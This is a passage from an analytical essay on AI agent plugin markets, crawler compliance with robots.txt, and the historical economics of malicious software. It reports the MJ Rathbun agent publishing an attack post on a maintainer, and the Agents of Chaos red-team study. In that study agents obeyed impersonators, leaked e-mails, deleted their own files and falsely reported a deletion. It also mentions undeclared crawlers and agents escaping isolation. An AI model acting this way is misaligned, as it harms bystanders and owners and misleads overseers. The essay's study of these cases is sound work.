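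Bouzoukas wants each marketplace to publish the share of its extensions that have a verified publisher and clear disclosures, and the time it takes to disable and remove a malicious extension. He recognises that marketplaces could game these numbers, so he also asks for logs that independent reviewers can sample. These logs would have to be stored securely, because a full record of what an agent did with someone's mail would be a target for attackers. He wants consumer protection agencies to enforce some of the duties and governments to require them in contracts for public services.

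Most of the duties Bouzoukas proposes require software that a marketplace builds once, which limits their cost, although verifying publishers and answering complaints would cost more as the marketplace grew. He doesn't ask for a person to review every new skill, which would take 50 full-time reviewers if 400 skills arrived each day and each review took an hour. A volunteer project such as the MCP registry, which by its own account can do little active moderation, would still struggle to meet a deadline for removals.

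Another objection is that strict rules keep out honest publishers and protect large companies. Bouzoukas concedes that standards can become a barrier to competition if compliance turns into a proprietary badge, but he thinks smaller marketplaces can manage these basic duties. His reply addresses the concern about small marketplaces better than the one about small publishers, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous.

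A company that controls a directory can exclude whole categories of software. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, for example, bar plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to other companies' services. This rule would have kept out postmark-mcp, but it also excludes honest connectors that volunteers write for companies that haven't made their own. Plugins are also supposed to offer something that ChatGPT doesn't already do, which protects OpenAI's own features from competition.

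The guidelines also forbid selling subscriptions and other digital goods through plugins. This weakens one incentive that might have kept a small publisher honest, because a publisher with no other business has little legitimate income to lose by cheating.

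## AI agents as participants in online communities

Agents also visit websites, join software projects and write to people who never chose to install them. A sandbox protects the agent owner's files but does little for these other people, who have to rely mostly on norms. The oldest norm for automated visitors is robots.txt, a text file.

### A request in a text file

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers not to fetch certain pages. The owner names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the addresses it should avoid. A compliant crawler reads the file first and follows it, but nothing forces it to. A crawler identifies itself only by a short name sent with each request, which its operator can change.

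Search engines had a good reason to comply, because they needed pages from websites, which in turn needed the readers that search engines sent. AI answers weaken this exchange. In a study cited by *terms.txt* (2026), people clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits without an AI summary and in 8% of visits with one.

The most widely reported measurements of compliance come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access. TollBit (2025) gives the figures up to mid-2025, Digiday reports the figure for the end of 2025, and PPC Land (2026) reports the latest.

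| Period | What TollBit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | Share of AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The same | 13.3% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | The same | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | Share of AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites | About 15% |

The last figure covers only Europe and only page fetchers, the bots that load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. It therefore doesn't show that compliance improved.

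The ninefold rise during 2025 doesn't prove that crawlers became less compliant either. A crawler that ignores robots.txt and picks pages at random will bypass the file more often if owners close more pages to crawlers, without changing its behavior. Owners had been closing pages quickly. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in some collections of training data. New bots also seem more compliant than they are, because a bot that nobody has named in robots.txt can't break a rule.

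ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation says the file may not apply to this bot because a person has asked for the page, and Perplexity and Google take a similar position on their own fetchers. Anthropic says all its bots obey the file, including the one that fetches pages for users. The companies disagree about what the norm covers. A person using a browser doesn't have to consult robots.txt, and an agent is arguably a kind of browser. But a website that depends on advertising loses just as much when an agent reads a page for someone as when a crawler copies it.

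This exemption is becoming more important. Crawling triggered by user requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a security company's estimate that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew almost eightyfold in a year.

Concealment is harder to defend than an openly stated exemption. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, reported that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler. *terms.txt* recounts that Perplexity used undeclared names and kept changing the network its requests came from. The law is unsettled on whether an agent must identify itself. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a temporary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it as an agent.

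Website owners can punish a crawler by excluding it, but they can lose readers as a result. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### An agent attacks a maintainer

On 10 February 2026 MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the proposal, which replaced one function with another that was 24% to 36% faster in tests.

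Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. As he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, matplotlib already required a human to be involved in each contribution, and he had reserved this task for beginners. He had spent longer describing it for them than he would have spent making the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

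The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided "AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", as 404 Media quotes it. The agent then linked to the post from the closed proposal, according to Willison (2026). Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly in discussions where people had linked directly to its post. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

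Nobody has established how much a person was involved. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software did the posting, but a person could still have told it what to post.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the agent as a "social experiment". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". They kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

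The operator also published the file of instructions that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don’t stand down", but its "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. If the published file is genuine, the agent's instructions included a written rule of good conduct, which did not prevent the attack.

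Sandboxing the agent did not protect Shambaugh either. The operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe, but the agent could still publish blog posts because that was one of its intended tasks.

Shambaugh replied on the closed proposal that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. In practice, nobody could hold this operator responsible. The operator never gave a name and had switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's identity but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. The operator later deleted the agent's virtual machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), but could still set up another agent under a new name.

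The outcome was very different when Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the case with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site's statement on the error drew more than 1,300 comments. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as an example of reputation working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed their trust.

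### Projects require a human

Matplotlib's rules now forbid bots and agents from opening proposals or commenting. Its *Contributing guide* also asks contributors whether they used AI and says maintainers will close AI-generated proposals for beginners' tasks. NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting code on their own, and The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bars all contributions by agents. silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's and forbids any use of AI on easy tasks.

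Less than two weeks after the attack, Golin (2026) proposed that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, copy matplotlib's rules. Another developer thought the ban on automated posting was too strict, because AI can help people who aren't fluent in English explain their changes. Golin replied that the rules allowed help with language, but that no human was involved when an agent submitted code by itself.

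The rules put a person's reputation at risk, since whoever submits an agent's code has to answer for it. They are much less effective against operators who don't care about them. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise as an agent, partly because its profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, OpenClaw's unofficial badge. If projects reject every openly identified agent, operators have a reason to hide that theirs are agents. Maintainers can ban an account, but the agent can easily return under another name.

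### Two weeks with six agents

An agent can also harm the person it works for by obeying somebody else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty AI researchers try to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave over two weeks in February 2026. The agents had their own virtual machines, on which they could run any command, as well as e-mail accounts, persistent memory files and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

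Shapira and colleagues present eleven case studies. They looked for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often these occur. They also let strangers talk to the agents, against OpenClaw's advice, though an agent in a public community can hardly avoid contact with strangers.

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost e-mail, said time was running out, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him details of 124 e-mails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an e-mail, but forwarded the whole e-mail with the number in it.

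A researcher impersonated the owner of an AI agent named Ash by changing his Discord display name to match the owner's. In the original channel, Ash detected that the user ID was wrong and refused his requests. In a new private channel, where it had no access to the earlier exchange, Ash accepted him as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave him administrative control.

Criticism also influenced the agents, but not usefully. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the researcher's name, which would have been a reasonable remedy. The researcher rejected each offer and demanded more, until Ash had deleted everyone's names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. When its owner then told it to stay, it immediately agreed. Unlike the rancher in Ellickson's study,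 who ignored his neighbours' complaints, Ash gave in to almost any complaint, fair or unfair, until its owner overruled it.

An agent can also be falsely accused. In another test, a researcher told Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret and then pressed it to delete the e-mail containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it reset its whole e-mail program and reported success, although the message was still on the provider's server. Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password. Like the Dirty Dozen's entries on harmless programs, this accusation could have misled anyone who relied on the list.

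Some of the attacks failed, and in one case the agents recognised that someone was trying to manipulate them. But a community can't rely on a norm if agents follow it in one channel but not in another.

### What a sanction needs

Criticism or exclusion can deter misconduct only if the offender has a lasting identity, remembers the penalty and has something to lose. Agents and their operators differ on all three:

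| | The agent | Its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | An account and some files, which the operator can replace or copy | A legal identity, which the community may not know |
| Memory | Files that the agent or operator can edit, and that may not cover every conversation | Ordinary human memory, or a company's records |
| Something to lose | Access to accounts, but no income or standing of its own | Money, reputation and sometimes liberty, if someone can identify them |

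Ash once refused to delete its whole memory file when the researcher who had complained about the post made this a condition of forgiveness. It said it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent", but within a week it deleted the same file for the man posing as its owner. If the refusal reflected anything like a fear of loss, that fear was too unreliable for a community to use as a deterrent.

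Sanctions therefore have to reach the operator. Under the deterrence condition, an anonymous hobbyist whose agent earns nothing has almost nothing to lose. A company such as OpenAI has much to lose and is publicly known to run ChatGPT-User, but its agent still fetches disallowed pages because few customers would leave over it. Being identifiable deters an operator only if someone is able and willing to penalize it.

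Technical containment can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) investigated the incident.

### Names and records for agents

Most proposals for identifying agents try to link each agent to an operator who can be held responsible for it. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable for their agents, make agents traceable to their owners, and require platforms to enforce these rules. NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

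Cloudflare's 2025 scheme, cited in *FP-Agent* (2026), recognises AI agents cryptographically. The operator signs an agent's requests much as a publisher signs a program, so an imitator can't use the agent's name. In July 2026 Cloudflare also proposed that requests name the company an agent acts for, since that company often uses tools that somebody else built.

Cloudflare's "Verified" status works as a simple reputation record. A bot that abuses a website's stated terms can lose the status, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. More than a fifth of web domains use its network, so Cloudflare calls this threat "a deterrent with teeth", according to PPC Land. Robots.txt never carried such a penalty for AI companies. Since 15 September, new sites on the network have also blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements.

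The threat of being blocked means little to an operator whose agent passes for a human visitor. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research showing that browsing agents can be distinguished from people by their behaviour, but also finds that the usual tests for keeping bots out don't reliably stop these agents. Cloudflare's power over so many sites is also a risk, since a mistaken decision could shut an honest agent out of much of the web.

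People can also pretend to be agents. Shambaugh mentions a Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity to humans posing as bots. An operator could write an attack and blame it on the agent, so a liability rule would work better if it didn't depend on proving which of them wrote it.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested the cruder remedy of charging agents about $100 in bitcoin for each contribution. The fee would discourage careless experiments, but, like the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick considered, it would hardly deter a rich operator. Projects would also have to identify which contributors were agents before charging them.

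Even if every agent had a permanent name, its record would help only if other agents and people used it well. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested something close to this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using a game in which each agent could give up resources to benefit another by a larger amount, after seeing how the other had recently behaved. Over several generations, groups of agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated much more than groups using Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, only the Claude groups did better. Results varied between runs of the same model.

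These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The large differences between them suggest that a public record doesn't produce cooperation by itself, because cooperation also depends on how each model responds to the record. The game was also easier than an open community in one important way, because no agent could escape a bad record by coming back under a new name.

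## What the cases share and what they predict for agent plugins

The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's game could not return under a new name. Most real publishers could, for anything from the price of a phone call to two years of unpaid work. The ecosystems also differed in how much a victim was worth and how long the harm stayed hidden:

| Ecosystem | Cost of a new name | Gain per victim | Time to detection | Who bears the loss | Who can remove a program | What happened |
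|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin boards | A phone call | Almost nothing, except a board's passwords | Often one run, longer for viruses | Users and sysops | Each sysop, for one board | A few dozen Trojan horses in three years, mostly vandalism |
| Windows programs from known companies | A new brand | Slightly more use of the program | Immediate, since icons are visible | Users | Users | Widespread clutter, no theft |
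| Adware | Low for affiliates, high for the companies | Advertising income while it stayed installed | Many users never noticed | Users | Users with anti-spyware tools | Claria, Direct Revenue and Zango gave up or failed by 2009 |
| Browser extensions | A new account | Search income, browsing data or passwords | Minutes to years | Users | The store, for everyone | NoScript's author backed down, but anonymous buyers and thieves didn't |
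| npm and PyPI | A new account | Passwords, keys or cryptocurrency | 20 minutes to three years | Programmers and their users | The registry, for new installations | Thieves hijacked trusted accounts |
| Linux distributions (XZ) | Over two years of useful work | Possible control of a server | 33 days | Server owners | Each distribution | The backdoor reached mostly pre-release systems |
| ClawHub | A week-old GitHub account | Up to a whole cryptocurrency wallet | Days to months | Users | ClawHub, for new installations | One campaign published 335 malicious skills |
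| MCP servers (postmark-mcp) | A new npm account | Copies of private e-mail | Within weeks | Users and their correspondents | npm, for new installations | Installed copies kept stealing after the package was gone |

Somebody eventually noticed every incident behind these entries, so typical detection times are probably longer.

### Why most publishers behaved

At least four things could explain why most publishers behaved well for so long: informal norms, the lack of ways to profit from abuse, the legal risk that named companies faced, and protective tools such as virus scanners. Each explanation predicts something different about when and where abuse should appear.

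If abuse was rare at first simply because it didn't pay, theft should have spread once criminals could collect money online, and it did. A new identity was about as easy to get on a bulletin board in 1988 as on ClawHub in 2026. Yet the Dirty Dozen listed only 63 Trojan horses after more than three years, while a single ClawHub campaign published more than five times as many malicious skills in about a week. A thief who empties cryptocurrency wallets also doesn't need a company to receive the money, unlike the man behind the AIDS disk. Easier payment may not explain the whole difference, because ClawHub's attackers could also generate skills by machine and reach people all over the world.

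Low profits can't explain the next period, though. By 2005 a Windows program could easily record a user's bank password and send it to the publisher, but the University of Washington's crawls found far more adware than keyloggers. An adware company, unlike a password thief, could point to a licence if sued, so the law probably steered identifiable companies towards abuse they could defend.

Having a lot to lose didn't make every company honest. Anderson, Bonneau and Stajano (2010) recall in *Inglorious Installers* that Sony, which had as much to lose as almost any publisher, installed a rootkit on people's Windows PCs to stop them from copying CDs. The rootkit hid itself deep in the operating system, made computers unstable and left them open to other malware. Dell drew criticism in 2005 for selling PCs with a toolbar that reported on their owners' browsing.

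Norms are the hardest explanation to test, because a publisher with a good reputation usually also has customers and a legal address. The best evidence comes from people who had access to others' computers and little to lose. The strangers who claimed the names of left-pad and its author's other packages could have run code on thousands of computers, but none is known to have done so.

Anderson and colleagues also checked how Linux packagers used a similar power. Ubuntu packages can include scripts that run with full control of the computer during installation. The researchers picked 200 of 27,499 packages at random and read their installation scripts. They report no attacks and one misuse, by an audio program that created a configuration link in a script instead of declaring it. If none of the 200 was an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, compared with the 12% of ClawHub's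 skills that Koi judged malicious. The programs themselves could also have contained harmful code. Ubuntu chooses who may upload packages, so the result is better evidence for norms combined with careful admission than for norms alone.

Protective tools can't explain the early calm, since programmers wrote virus detectors only after viruses appeared. They do explain some later improvement. Adware companies failed after users got tools to remove adware, and infections at Download.com fell sharply after it began scanning.

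The evidence favours low profits as the explanation for good behaviour on bulletin boards, and a combination of names, customers and courts as the explanation for good behaviour by large Windows publishers. But nobody can now say how much each contributed before about 2000. No one counted downloads from bulletin boards, and a program that copied files without getting caught would look well behaved today. The MALFEX packages lasted up to three years on npm despite modern scanning, so a program that stole files carefully on a bulletin board might never have been noticed. The surviving records also favour safer boards, because a board that spread too many Trojan horses would have lost its callers and left few records. Home internet connections, online payment, antivirus software and a mass audience also arrived close together, so their separate effects are very hard to isolate.

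### What the owner of a market gains

A publisher's opportunities also depend on the market's owner, who decides whether to check programs, limit them or do neither. Anderson and colleagues compared ten platforms, including Windows, the iPhone, Firefox and Facebook, to find out why some protected users so much better than others. They ranked each platform by how well a user can tell what a program is doing (transparency) and how tightly the system limits it (confinement). Platforms of the same type tended to rank close together. Phones protected users' data much better than desktop computers did, and the researchers concluded that the reasons were economic, not technical.

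Their best evidence comes from Microsoft, which treated two kinds of outside code very differently. In the late 1990s, it found that faulty drivers, the programs that operate hardware, caused 44% of Windows NT crashes. These crashes hurt the reputation of Windows, so Microsoft set up a laboratory to test drivers. Applications that spied on users did not make Windows crash, and Microsoft did little about them.

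A new platform needs programs to attract users and users to attract programmers. Its owner therefore cares most about growth at first and tries to make programs easy to write. If a program then harms users, they bear most of the harm, a situation economists call moral hazard. The owner becomes stricter when bad programs damage its brand, or when it has the resources to check every program and is the only distributor, as Apple is on the iPhone.

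The rankings are subjective, as Anderson and colleagues admit. Phones also had the advantage of being new, so their makers could impose limits before programmers had written anything those limits would break. By 2010 Apple had the same sandbox technology on both the iPhone and the Mac, but Mac programs still ran with all the user's permissions unless their developers chose to confine them. Both explanations fit that difference.

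Under either explanation, a new agent platform could start out strict. OpenAI did so with its plugins in 2023 and its directory in December 2025, and its brand is at stake in both. OpenClaw, a hobby project with few staff, let nearly anyone publish. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers admitted they couldn't review so many skills in time, which left users to check the skills themselves.

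Anthropic has a brand to protect and many more staff, but it has also left some customers to check add-ons for malware themselves. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), the company opened a marketplace for Claude add-ons to customers on its Team plan in February 2026. It added malware scanning in August, but only for Enterprise plans, which require at least 20 seats.

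Anderson and colleagues propose insurance as one remedy. An insurer that had to pay whenever a program did harm would want platforms to limit and record what programs do.

### Five predictions

The older cases suggest five predictions about markets for agent plugins. These predictions fit the evidence, but that is weaker support than a successful forecast would be, because patterns are easy to find once the outcome is known.

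The cases suggest that publishers with a reputation to protect will mostly avoid theft but will test the grey zone, where they harm users in ways they can still defend. This prediction has little direct support so far. ClawHub's financial adviser skill recommended products through commission links, which is the kind of conduct predicted, but it took those links from a domain that Unit 42 had already seen in malicious campaigns, so its publisher was hardly a respectable company. OpenAI's page fetcher, which loads pages that websites have asked it not to, is a better example of a named company in the grey zone, but it isn't a plugin.

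The cases predict that people with throwaway accounts will steal, and they have. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* traces the 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which published 677, or 57%. Koi counted only 341 over almost the same dates, and *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a third figure. Although the totals differ, VPNCentral and Koi both found that a very small number of attackers did most of the harm.

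Attackers are also likely to take over trusted names. At first they mostly imitated names, as with postmark-mcp and "clawhubb", which is easier when nobody checks names and few publishers have had time to earn much trust. Takeovers came later. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes 487 public code repositories that the security firm AIR found carrying an attacker's files in November. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers and had been altered by the attacker using a stolen GitHub token.

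Agent plugin markets will probably start screening after the first wave of attacks. OpenClaw announced VirusTotal's scans 11 days after the first malicious uploads to ClawHub, which was fast, but people had already installed the malicious skills. OpenAI, by contrast, reviewed plugins in 2023 before any such wave. Anderson and colleagues' account of a sole distributor explains the difference, so the prediction should apply only to open markets.

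Limits on what a program can do will probably come last, because they break existing programs. Mozilla took 13 years to confine Firefox extensions, and npm ran install scripts by default until 2026. Agent skills still have few limits. Unit 42 notes that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

OpenClaw is only a year old, however, so it is too early to judge whether its limits came late. Compatibility may not be the main obstacle to such limits, since AgentBound confined MCP servers without modifying them and hardly slowed them down. Agents are harder to confine because people want them to read mail, use accounts and run commands. The industry also began with a more restrictive design, ChatGPT's 2023 plugins, before MCP servers and skills appeared.

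### What AI changes

A language model can read every skill that reaches a marketplace, while a person might need three months to read one large program. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills. A model can also judge a file by what it would do. In an example from Google Cloud, VirusTotal's AI reader flagged a settings file that would make a programming tool download and run hidden code when someone opened the project. A human analyst confirmed that the file was malicious.

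Having a model screen skills first could make human review practical. Suppose 400 skills arrive each day and 1% of them are malicious. If the model catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 24 skills a day, roughly four of them correctly. If each skill takes an hour to check, three reviewers working eight-hour days could check the flagged skills, whereas checking all 400 would take 50 reviewers. The model would still miss about one malicious skill every five days.

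Real scanners are much less consistent. Constantin reports that seven of them agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. Trail of Bits, a security firm, got past ClawHub's detector and several others, and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

Agents may also choose skills without any human judgement. The OpenClaw agent that helped with Koi's audit had been regularly installing new skills from ClawHub. NoScript's users complained because they could see what had changed, and their pressure worked. That pressure is weaker when agents choose the skills, because an agent that receives a commission link won't complain and its owner may never learn which skill supplied the advice. In the deterrence condition, the chance of getting caught falls most for abuse that only an annoyed person would notice.

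An agent could check a publisher's record before every installation, which people rarely do. VirusTotal (2026) has experimented with plugins that make reputation part of an agent's decisions, "not something a human checks afterwards". But if millions of agents used the same records, one faked score could mislead all of them.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. The deterrence condition leaves out the cost of an attack, but that cost may be the main obstacle for a thief with no reputation or income to lose. If a campaign costs $5,000 and reaches 1,000 people, it is profitable only if the thief steals more than $5 per person on average. If it costs $500, the thief needs only a little more than 50 cents per person, so people with little to steal become worth attacking.

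Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers combine software for testing defences with cheap open models. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only basic instructions found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. Analysts also told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes the hackers harder to recognise by their tools.

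The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks it described hit organisations' internet-facing systems, so they are only indirect evidence about plugin markets. Some AI-assisted criminals are still clumsy. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes a specialist who thought someone with no ransomware skills could have run one recent attack, but another analyst suspected the AI had made up the bitcoin address for the ransom.

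In communities that make newcomers earn trust, an attacker may gain more from AI that does ordinary programming work cheaply than from AI that hacks cheaply. An agent that can fix bugs could do much of the work behind a reputation like Jia Tan's for several false identities at once, and for far less than a programmer would cost. Debian's rule that existing developers normally meet an applicant in person would still be an obstacle, but XZ had no such rule.

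### Two forecasts

In 2025, Second Thoughts compared AI agents with Windows 95. Microsoft couldn't remove that system's openness without breaking thousands of programs, so it spent years moving users to another system, Windows NT. The article argues that agents are insecure for the same reason, because their usefulness depends on being able to do almost anything.

The author knew of no real attacks that tricked agents with malicious instructions, except for research papers with hidden text asking AI tools for a good review. Within months, researchers found hidden instructions in real skills. But the author correctly warned that the quiet period would not last and that things would move faster than in the 1970s. OpenClaw had about two months before its first wave of malicious skills, compared with at least a decade for viruses on personal computers.

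The comparison with Windows may even be too hopeful. Computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system in 1995, so Microsoft could move its users to one. Second Thoughts points out that nobody knows how to make modern AI systems secure by design. Existing methods either restrict what an agent can do or make attacks harder without ruling them out. Defenders do respond much faster than they did in 1995, as ClawHub's 11-day response suggests.

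Mark Nottingham, who works on web standards, thinks AI agents also lack the defined role that browsers have on the web. A browser is a "user agent", which acts for its user in dealings with websites and gives every site the same limited powers. Nottingham (2026), in *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, calls this a form of collective bargaining. Standards bodies settle the terms in public, every user gets the same deal, and people can switch browsers if they dislike how one represents them. Without such a role for AI agents, each user has to trust whatever the agent's maker decided.

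Nottingham doesn't think a sandbox can replace this role, because "sandboxing isn't bargaining". A sandbox enforces limits but doesn't settle what they should be. If every agent can ask for intrusive permissions, people will give in out of exhaustion, as they do with cookie banners. Most of the MCP servers in the AgentBound study needed access to both the network and the settings that often hold passwords, which supports this worry.

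He suggests building limits into the tools that agents call and making those limits standard everywhere. For instance, a standard e-mail tool might block e-mails to a new address just after the agent has read a stranger's message, unless the user agrees. This would have prevented the invoice theft described earlier even if the model did not recognise the trick. If every agent used the same tool, a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one. Windows achieved something similar when it began asking users to confirm each request to pin an icon.

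Shared standards don't always work, however. AI companies disagree about whether one of them, robots.txt, applies to their page fetchers. A browser's limits are stronger because the browser enforces them in code, so a standard for agents would need to be enforced in a similar way. Nottingham also concedes that browsers sometimes fail their users, and that people can easily choose the wrong limits while they are still working out what agents are for. He expects agents to do well inside companies even without a standard, because contracts will govern them there. For everyone else, he leaves open whether the rules will come from a slow public process, like the web's, or from a single company, as Apple sets them for the iPhone.
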